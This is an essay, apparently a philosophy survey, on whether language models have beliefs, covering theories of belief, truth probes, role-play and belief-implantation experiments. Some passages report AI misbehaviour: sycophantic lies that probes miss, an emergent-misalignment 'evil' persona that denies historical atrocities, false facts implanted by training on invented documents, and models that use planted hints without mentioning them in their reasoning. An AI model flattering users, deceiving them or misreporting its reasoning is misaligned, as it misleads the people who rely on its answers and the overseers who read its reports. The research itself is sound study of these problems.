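Some theorists think that one function of beliefs is to show loyalty. Eric Funkhouser argues that certain beliefs mark people as members of a group, and that people are motivated to form them because membership has benefits. Daniel Williams adds that people need reasons for the beliefs they want to hold, so pundits and television channels compete to supply those reasons. These accounts differ from the cheerleading explanation of survey answers, in which partisans say things they don't believe. Funkhouser's loyal partisans have come to believe what they say, so paying them to be accurate needn't change their answers.

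Porot and Mandelbaum reply that signalling can't be the main purpose of belief. People believe that their trousers are too warm for the weather, or that a certain café is open, and neither belief affects their standing in a group. Even a partisan needs ordinary beliefs about what her friends will approve of before she can choose the right signal. Porot and Mandelbaum also object that Funkhouser and Williams treat beliefs as public. If believing were just signalling, a religious leader who had secretly become an atheist would still believe in God as long as he kept preaching. This objection is strong against anyone who identifies belief with the signal, but someone can hold that the wish to belong causes many political beliefs without identifying the two.

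Hugo Mercier uses Sperber's notion of reflective belief to explain why some professed beliefs have so little effect on what people do. His example is the story that powerful people were running a child-abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria. Many people repeated it online, but only one man stormed the restaurant to free the children. Mercier concludes that the others believed it only reflectively, which meant they could endorse the story without acting on it. Porot and Mandelbaum note that his book came out less than a year before 6 January 2021, when a crowd that said the election had been stolen attacked the Capitol. They also see no need for a second kind of belief, since fragmentation would let someone believe the story while online but not while walking past the restaurant.

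If people hold their beliefs in separate fragments, it is harder to tell what experiments that pay for correct answers measure. A dollar might stop a man from misreporting his belief, or it might lead him to consult a different fragment, in which case he was sincere with and without the payment.

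## Do theories of belief apply to language models?

Nobody doubts that the man has beliefs, whether or not he was sincere, but it is an open question whether a language model has any. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to continue text. Given "To be or not to", it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the words that actually came next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that the resulting model can continue almost any text but can't reliably hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further on sample dialogues and on people's rankings of its answers, which usually makes it respond like a helpful assistant. But it learned from the writing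 of many authors, and with a suitable prompt it can write just as fluently in the voice of a pirate or a flat-earther. When a neighbour says "The shop closes at six", the usual explanation is that she believes it, but a chatbot might produce the same sentence only because its current character would be likely to say it.

### What the network represents

Representationalists want to know whether anything inside a model represents the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) collects conditions for such representation from five kinds of theory and argues that language models meet them all. Its main example is a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the network's internal activity,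 classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

This alone shows only that the information is there, as a tree's age is in its rings, and not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore altered the activity that corresponded to a particular square, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using the information. It also did well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

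Many theories also require a representation to have the function of tracking something, as the magnets in Dretske's bacteria do. Goldstein and Levinstein think training can supply functions much as evolution does, because it keeps weights that perform well. They answer the objection that training selects for predicting text, not for tracking the world, by arguing that tracking the world can be a means to predicting text. For example, a model that represents some physics will better predict a physics textbook. The bacteria support this reply, because their magnets track something only as a means to survival.

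But belief requires more than representation. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that beliefs must also help to guide action, and they leave open whether anything in a language model does this in the right way. Models that work as agents can split a programming task into parts, write the code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent acts on beliefs about the code. Two objections to this explanation don't seem decisive. The agent's goals come from the user's instructions, but employees also pursue goals that other people set. Goldstein and Levinstein add that each session starts from a blank slate, but some systems now carry information from one conversation to the next.

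Goldstein and Levinstein take instability more seriously. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, so it is hard to see the answers as serving one goal or expressing one set of beliefs. They suggest in reply that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a single agent may want to please everyone and so say things it doesn't believe. If the second suggestion is right, the model can still have one set of beliefs, but its assertions are poor evidence of them.

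Grace Helton's view of belief, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, raises another difficulty. She argues that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong contrary evidence. A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The model can still adapt to information in a conversation, but it usually loses that information afterwards. It might therefore make something like present judgements but have no standing beliefs, because the information stored in its weights can't change in response to evidence.

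Psychofunctionalists set a higher standard. If beliefs are states that cause discomfort when evidence contradicts them, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold, language models probably have none. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) responds that this standard may be right for human psychology but too narrow for minds in general. Similarly, vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell, and a biologist who studies vision in all animals needs a concept that covers both. Shevlin admits that we might not find a similarly useful concept of belief.

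### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, so on his account a system with no experiences could be an in-between case at best. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any AI system is conscious, so he proposes the term "belief\*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if, roughly:

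- it consistently outputs this, or something equivalent, when someone asks
- it often does so when the fact bears on another question
- it rarely outputs the opposite or professes ignorance
- it draws obvious conclusions from the fact when they matter to its answer
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it meets contrary evidence.

A single sentence is evidence mainly of the first tendency. Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 did well on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but failed the test in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded that it was cobalt. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the example is weak evidence about current ones. The test still applies, though, and a model can pass it for one sentence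 and fail it for another that it produces just as confidently.

The concept seems more natural when applied to robots. Suppose someone secretly moves a patient's pills, and a nursing robot goes to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved the pills. Most people would say that the robot thought the pills were there. Schwitzgebel predicts that we will soon drop the asterisk and simply call such states beliefs.

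Dennett's interpretationism applies to language models without qualification, because it depends only on patterns of behaviour. It also attributes beliefs to a chess machine, which some people find absurd. Shevlin points out that a chess machine's "beliefs" concern a single game, whereas a language model has belief-like states about nearly everything people write about and can combine them. Cohen, by contrast, defines belief in terms of feeling, so on his definition a system that feels nothing could at most accept a claim as a premise.

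Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Schwitzgebel in their 2025 book, *Going Whole Hog*. As Millière and Buckner describe the argument, answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts the everyday observation that models answer people's questions should also accept that models have beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever don't think we need to look inside the network before attributing beliefs to it.

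The argument is weakest at its first step. A parking machine "answers" when a driver asks it for the fee, but nobody infers that it has intentions. Language models do far more than parking machines, and Cappelen and Dever can reply that we reliably tell real answers from responses like the machine's. But people learned to recognise answers by talking to other people, whose answers nearly always come with beliefs. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that this skill is reliable for systems that learned to imitate those answers.

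### "It only predicts the next word"

Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they string words together according to probabilities without understanding them. On this view, we can explain everything a model outputs by its training or its arithmetic, so we don't need to mention beliefs. Millière and Buckner call one version of this reasoning the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating the task that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The same reasoning would imply that people only reproduce, because natural selection favoured leaving descendants.

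In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that an explanation makes beliefs superfluous only if it competes with the explanation by beliefs and is better. Often the two don't compete. A neuroscientist's account of why a woman picked up her umbrella is compatible with saying that she thought it would rain. Similarly, continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a reasoning task. The explanation "it predicts the next word" also fits any output, so it doesn't help anyone foresee what a model will say about the shop.

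They concede that training offers a rival explanation when a model describes feelings. A model that has read millions of such descriptions would probably produce them whether or not it felt anything. Shevlin, one of their co-authors, extends this worry to everything models say about their own mental states. If he is right, "I believe that the shop closes at six" is worse evidence of what a model believes than "The shop closes at six". Ann can use the transparency method to get from the claim about the shop to the claim about her belief, but a model may only be copying how people talk about themselves.

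Sceptics also point to mistakes. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models have given this answer even when the user changed the riddle to say that the *mother* had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people who say that Moses took two of each animal onto the Ark, when it was Noah. Such slips don't show that people can't reason, so they don't show that models can't either. This is a fair reply to isolated mistakes, but a model whose answers on a subject changed with every rewording would fail Schwitzgebel's test for beliefs\* about that subject, whatever the reason.

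Grzankowski and colleagues limit their conclusion to "F-belief", named after Fodor, which is an internal state with the right content and causal role. Human belief may involve more, such as feelings or self-awareness, but they still regard F-belief as a real mental state. Their replies to sceptics show that models could have F-beliefs, but evidence about particular models is needed to show that they do.

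### Words without contact with the world

Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to imitate one of them, though it has never seen anything on land. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't say anything useful about the catapult, because it has learned only from words. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

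Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about them, and this writing affects the network, so cats are causally connected to the model. Besides, a system can represent something that didn't cause its state. A barometer can represent a coming storm, for example, even though a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The objection also applies to fewer models now that many process images as well as text.

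A model's words might get their meaning from the community that wrote its training text, as Putnam's word "elm" got its meaning from people who could recognise elms. But on Kripke's account of names, a speaker has to *intend* to use a name to refer to the same thing as the people she learned it from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that models can't plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires.

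Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether models could pass on the meaning of human writing without any intentions, as a library does. They find this view defensible for most text, even new text. It is harder to defend when a model seems to invent a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just made from typed characters. No earlier writer used the name for that thing, so the model would seem to need an intention to refer to it.

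If a model's sentences are meaningless, the disquotational principle can't be applied to them, because they express no propositions. But the model could still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a person who reads French sentences aloud phonetically without knowing French. She has plenty of beliefs, even though the sentences may mean nothing when she says them.

### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that thinking of a chatbot as playing a role would let users talk about what it believes and wants "without falling into the trap of anthropomorphism". The suggestion works well for some strange outputs. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business in its offices, it generated a message that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. We can treat this message as part of a role without supposing that Claude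 had a false belief about its clothes. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) similarly treats talking with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

Shevlin considers the view that models have no mental states at all and only seem to, as fictional characters do. This is a stronger view than that of Shanahan and colleagues, who didn't claim that there is nothing behind the role. Shevlin objects that a performance normally depends on a performer. An actor can play an angry man convincingly because she has real beliefs about how angry people behave. If a model has no beliefs, we need another explanation of why its characters are so predictable.

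One possible answer is that a chatbot's character emerges from scraps of many people's writing, much as a picture emerges in a Surrealist game where each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. The picture can make sense even though nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than current assistants, which keep a steady character while they search the web and take in new information.

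His objection shows that something in the model must track how things are. But the model might do this with representations that fall short of belief, a possibility Goldstein and Levinstein left open. Role-play also affects sentences differently depending on their subject. An actor who plays a pharmacist and says "Take two a day" is only repeating a script, but a model playing a pharmacist may draw on the same medical information that it uses as an assistant. Its sentence could then be good evidence of what it represents about the drug, though not of what it represents about itself.

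### Who or what would have the belief?

One network can take part in thousands of conversations at once, playing an assistant in most and a pirate in a few. If it writes "The shop closes at six" in one of them, and the sentence expresses a belief, it isn't obvious what holds that belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says a system has "quasi-beliefs" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. The term lets him ask what has these quasi-beliefs without deciding whether they are real beliefs.

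Chalmers concludes that in a conversation with a language model, we talk to a "thread", which lasts as long as the conversation's context passes from one step to the next, even if the company switches to a different model halfway through. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, he rejects the model itself, meaning the network's design and weights, as the thing we talk to because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects the hardware, because a single conversation may move from a server in New York to another in Texas, while each server handles many conversations. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison to an online shopping cart, which is a single cart to the shopper even though machines around the world keep it going.

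Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, as interpretationists, look for an entity whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires to it. A whole model fails this test. Schwitzgebel, for example, found that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. If each conversation has its own believer, these answers come from different believers who disagree, so neither believer is inconsistent. But one could then explain away inconsistency too easily by introducing a new believer whenever an answer changed, much as Marley-Payne's view allows a new task whenever behaviour changes. Goldstein and Lederman therefore also require that we don't divide the system too finely.

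Jonathan Birch thinks nothing in a language model lasts long enough to be the speaker we imagine. The network runs once for each word or piece of a word, so even a five-word sentence takes several runs, and he thinks little connects one run to the next except the transcript.

Beckmann and Butlin answer that each run also uses the results of internal processing at earlier points in the text. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the 101st step has 64,000 such connections to earlier ones (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier positions). They argue that earlier processing directly shapes later processing, somewhat as a person's earlier thoughts shape her later ones, even if the earlier results add no new information because the same network would compute them again from the same transcript. A different model would have to start again from the transcript. They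 therefore prefer the "virtual instance", one model running one conversation, to Chalmers's thread.

Beckmann and Butlin also take characters, or personas, more seriously than defenders of the role-play view do. When researchers further trained models on insecure computer code, the models began to act like a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Other researchers have found patterns of internal activity that correspond to such characters. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the believer might be a persona rather than the virtual instance, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which a model adopts it. They don't think there is enough evidence yet to choose between these possibilities.

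The choice affects what a sentence is evidence of. Suppose a user mentions that the corner shop closes at six, and the chatbot, in its usual assistant persona, later outputs "The shop closes at six":

| Possible believer | What the sentence is evidence of | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model** | Very little, since the user supplied the claim | Whether it gives the same answer in new conversations |
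| **The virtual instance** | What it has learned in this conversation | Whether its later answers here rely on the claim |
| **The thread** | The same, even if another model takes over | Whether the new model's answers rely on the claim too |
| **A persona in one conversation** | What the assistant believes, but not what a pirate in the same chat believes | Whether the persona has changed |
| **A persona across conversations** | Very little, as for the model | Whether the assistant gives the same answer in new conversations |

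Whether the believer is the model or each conversation matters less for "Paris is the capital of France", which a model will affirm in nearly every conversation and persona. But it affects how to count repeated answers. Suppose a researcher puts one question to a model in a hundred new conversations. If the model is the believer, she has questioned one believer a hundred times. If each conversation has its own believer, she has questioned a hundred believers, but they share the same training, so their agreement is no more independent than that of a hundred people who read the same newspaper.

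## Do a language model's statements match its internal states?

Repeated answers from one model add little evidence, so researchers also look inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why this approach suits a language model better than a person. Researchers can pay people for accurate answers, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. However, anyone with a copy of a model can read every number it computes and change some of them to see the effect, while nobody can record everything that happens in a person's brain.

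### Four standards for a belief inside a network

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal state must be like before it is useful to treat it as a belief. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. **Accuracy.** The state should mostly be right about things the model has had every chance to learn. If it marked "Paris is the capital of France" as false, it couldn't help to explain why the model answers geography questions well.
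2. **Coherence.** Two descriptions of the same situation should get the same verdict, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The state should also cover combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
3. **Uniformity.** The same kind of state should mark truth across subjects. One that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail.
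4. **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Researchers then alter its activity so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the accuracy standard is close to Davidson's principle of charity. The uniformity standard is more debatable. A model could track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, and they admit that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. They want uniformity mainly because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the right answer.

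### How a probe works

As a sentence passes through a network, each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, each with a label saying whether it is true or false. She records the activations at the last word in one layer, then trains a simple classifier to recover the labels from them. The classifier never sees the sentences. Most truth probes multiply each activation h by a weight w, add up the results and turn the total into a probability:

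P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + b))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b. Suppose there are only two activations, their weights are 2 and −1, and b is −1. A sentence with activations 2 and 1 gets a total of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. A sentence with activations 0 and 1 gets a total of −2 and a probability of 0.12.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Researchers test the use standard by steering, which means pushing the activations along this direction while the model runs, and then checking whether the output changes.

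*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that read layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and distinguished true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. So when such a model outputs something false, its internal states may still contain the information that the statement is false. But the accuracy alone doesn't show that the probe detects truth rather than something that usually accompanies it.

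### Why the first truth probes failed

The probes of 2022 and 2023 had this flaw. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained theirs on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained the word "not". In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tried the same method on negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

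Collin Burns and colleagues had developed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It adds "True" and then "False" to each statement and looks for a direction in the model's internal states that classifies the two versions oppositely. The method in effect uses coherence alone, and it also failed to generalise. Many properties besides truth are coherent in this way, including being believed by most Westerners.

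Later work partly explains why probes have trouble with negation. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence is negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) adds that the problem depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple positive sentences were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, their verdicts were almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers. One possible explanation is that the early layers encode whether "Paris" and "capital of France" go together, and "not" takes effect only later. This is a little like Mandelbaum's account of how people understand negation, though the result doesn't suggest that the model *believes* the positive sentence first.

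Probes still don't transfer reliably. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The gap was smaller in models that hadn't yet been trained for conversation, and training a probe on every kind of example at once closed it. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists further weaknesses, such as sensitivity to paraphrases and typos.

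*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a model's instructions always call for the correct answer, a probe can't distinguish a representation of truth from a representation of the required output. Testing the probe on more examples of the same kind won't reveal the confusion, so researchers need cases in which the true answer and the required answer differ.

### Do current models meet the standards?

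Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, apply all four standards to language models. Large models do well on accuracy. They also do well on use, because steering reliably changes their output. Coherence is only moderate. Probes trained on varied data find directions that work across subjects, which Mendozza and Søgaard count towards uniformity. The results are best for individual attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the models can have beliefs according to some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

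The conclusion about uniformity is less reassuring than it sounds. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted to use a probe on subjects where nobody could check its results, but a direction that a probe finds only after training on many subjects may not work on a new one.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives more evidence that models use their internal representations of correctness. It found that models tend to stand by answers they internally represent as correct and to retract those they represent as incorrect, even when the representation is wrong. Steering the representation towards "incorrect" made retraction much more common, and steering it towards "correct" suppressed it. The representation follows the model's own view of an answer even when that view is mistaken, as a belief should, so it can be a guide to the model's errors in a way that a state tracking only the facts could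 not.

### What a model represents when it plays Darwin

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will affirm that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model also represents the claim as true. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B fifteen personas, ten historical figures and five typical people of an era. For each persona, they wrote 120 false claims that the person would have believed and 120 false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

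They read the model's state with truth probes, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also made the model assert each claim and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, the broadly "evil" character that can result from training on insecure code or, as here, on bad medical advice. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

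| How the model acquired its character | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Training on sample answers in character** | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| **Deeper character training** | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| **Emergent misalignment** | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model's figures concern other falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities, so the last row isn't strictly comparable.

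Telling the model to be Darwin produced a convincing Darwin every time but hardly changed the probe's readings. Training on sample answers hardly changed them either. In these cases, the model's "yes" is poor evidence of what it represents about light. Deeper training in the character's voice and worldview changed the readings more. After this training, Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often.

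Backing down is an imperfect sign of disbelief, because chatbots back down easily. The model trained on sample answers also abandoned about a third of the true claims its character would have made. But it abandoned 86 per cent of the period falsehoods and almost all the false claims its character would have rejected, so a general readiness to back down can't explain the whole pattern. Probe scores also predicted which claims the model would defend. It defended about 7 per cent of claims with scores one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above.

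A language model's statements are linked to its internal states, but only weakly. For some kinds of claim, the misaligned models changed little internally even though their behaviour had changed a lot. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that probes and behaviour can each mislead when used alone. They also acknowledge that their probes may partly measure how plausible a claim sounds. This matters for claims about the aether, which was a respectable theory, unlike many of the simple falsehoods that researchers use to train probes.

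### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also choose a falsehood, try to make a model believe it, and see how far the change spreads. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, ranging from believable news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B. In the first, they put the claim in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. In the second, they edited the model's weights directly. In the third, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

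One of the false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that merely repeated this claim wouldn't apply it in other tasks, so the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompt and the documents led the model to use most of the false claims in such tasks, but direct editing mostly failed to do so.

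The researchers next challenged models that had learned the claim through either of the two methods that had worked. They told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had got the claim from a prompt often dropped it, while those that had trained on documents usually kept it, except when it was blatantly absurd. Longer reasoning made little difference to Qwen3-32B, even though the researchers had instructed it to look for contradictions.

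In the gravity example, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Ben showed a similar division between tasks when he told himself that the bridge was closed but drove towards it.

An ordinary truth probe classified most of the claims as true, whether they came from documents or from a prompt. The researchers therefore ran a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims, added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing, and searched for any direction in the model's activations that would separate all the true claims from all the false ones. The resulting probes detected most of the implanted false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events that were merely conceivable.

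A linear probe can flag a claim as false even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. Slocum and colleagues note that their documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference. The probe's misses are more informative, since they show that a linear probe can fail to distinguish a false claim from knowledge.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, whose prompts barely moved the probe. This may be because one kind of prompt argued for a particular claim, while the other described a character and required the model to infer what he would think, but nobody has tested this explanation directly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen prompts by first training a model on documents that agreed with whatever facts its prompt contained. This worked better than prompting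 alone, but the model still abandoned those facts when users kept challenging them.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that researchers could find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this without looking inside any network. They asked whether a single hidden number, a degree of belief, could predict everything a model outputs about a case.

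The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from a patient's records whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

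Each case came with 16 prompts: one for a numerical probability, two for a rougher rating and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision. Some of the decisions were equivalent but framed differently. For example, acting if the probability is above one in three is the same policy as taking a bet that wins two points or loses one, or acting when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1. The probability that the model answers "yes" to decision j is then given by

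logit P(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and βⱼ is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The number αⱼ reflects how ready the model is to say "yes" to that question, and βⱼ reflects how closely its answers follow its degree of belief.

Suppose α is 1.39 and β is 2. The model is then equally likely to say "yes" or "no" when z is one third. It says "yes" 80 per cent of the time when z is 0.5 and 20 per cent when z is 0.2. If α is 0.35 and β is 0.5, the two answers are still equally likely when z is one third, but the model says "yes" 59 per cent of the time when z is 0.5 and 41 per cent when z is 0.2. Its degree of belief would then have little effect on its answers.

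To test the equation, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and then predicted its answers in cases they had held out. They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of outcomes that the predictions put in the right order (0.5 is chance). Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. The nine models were DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 in its 4B, 12B and 27B versions, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra.

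Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. It should have if the model had one state behind its estimates and another behind its bets.

Simply asking a model for the hidden number also worked fairly well. For the best models, the stated probability alone predicted the model's choices with over 90 per cent of the power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less informative. The weaker models were also more sensitive to wording, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say "yes" to an equivalent decision. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

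The probability a model states can depend on the reasoning it writes first. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several separate times and asked for probabilities after each. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Much of what they measured therefore seems closer to a judgement made at the time than to a standing belief, and it depends partly on the conversation as well as on the model.

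The study does not establish what produces the pattern. The hidden number is part of a statistical description, and nobody checked whether anything in the networks corresponds to it. A model might compute one estimate and use it for every answer, or work out each answer separately from the same clues and arrive at compatible results. The difference matters to a representationalist but need not matter to a dispositionalist or an interpretationist. The equation might also fit a model that consistently answered in character as a pessimistic doctor, in which case z would describe the doctor. The study also covered only single choices about yes-or-no questions, a small part of what models now do.

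### Does evidence from inside need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes can't settle what a model believes unless researchers also study how it behaves in many settings. Their main argument concerns acceptance as policy, where a model uses a claim as a premise without believing it. The state representing that claim would still influence the model's output, be fairly coherent and appear across subjects, so it could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief.

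A shop's chatbot might be instructed to assume that the shop closes at six. A probe might well classify that claim as true. To find out whether the chatbot believes it, Friedman and Duede would vary the circumstances. A belief should change with the evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas an accepted premise may depend on the stakes. Similarly, they argue that researchers could discover fragmented beliefs only by observing what a model does in different contexts.

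Researchers need to know what a model does before they can interpret a direction in its activations. The general lesson comes from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never guess that feathers help birds fly. She would need to know about flight before she could ask what a feather contributes to it.

Defenders of internal methods reply that behaviour is the weaker evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that we have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but perfect access to what happens inside models. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) adds that what models say about themselves often reflects surface patterns in language. Its experiments also show that internal measurements can take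 context into account.

In one study, researchers gave Llama-3 70B, Gemma-3 27B and Qwen3-4B questions such as "What is the capital of France?" along with a false claim that it was New York. As each model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate run that prompted it to describe what they represented. They counted how often "Paris" and "New York" appeared in these descriptions, across all layers and steps, and subtracted the false answer's share from the true answer's. For Llama, the typical difference was 0.61 with no false claim, 0.27 when the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post, and 0.20 when it came from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Amplifying one of the two answers inside the models steered their final choice in 67 to 85 per cent of cases.

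This answers the complaint that internal methods ignore context, but not the complaint about acceptance. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as whatever representation guides the response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. When they told Gemma to treat the user's word as absolutely authoritative, the balance shifted to 0.49 in favour of the false answer. A person who followed that instruction would be accepting the claim for the sake of the conversation.

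Friedman and Duede seem right that a probe alone can't make this distinction. In the study of implanted facts, an ordinary probe classified a false claim in the prompt as true, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Behaviour alone isn't enough either, because the role-play results show that a model playing Darwin convincingly may still represent the claim that the aether exists as false. The two sides are close in practice, since Friedman and Duede don't want researchers to give up probes, and the most informative experiments already combine them with tests of behaviour.

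### Can models describe their own states?

If models could report their internal states, researchers would need probes less. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, finds the evidence mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it seemed to draw on information that other models lacked. But Siyuan Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Models are also bad at explaining their answers. When researchers planted hints in a prompt, the models used them but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Similarly, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study never mentioned the position of the stockings, though it influenced their choices.

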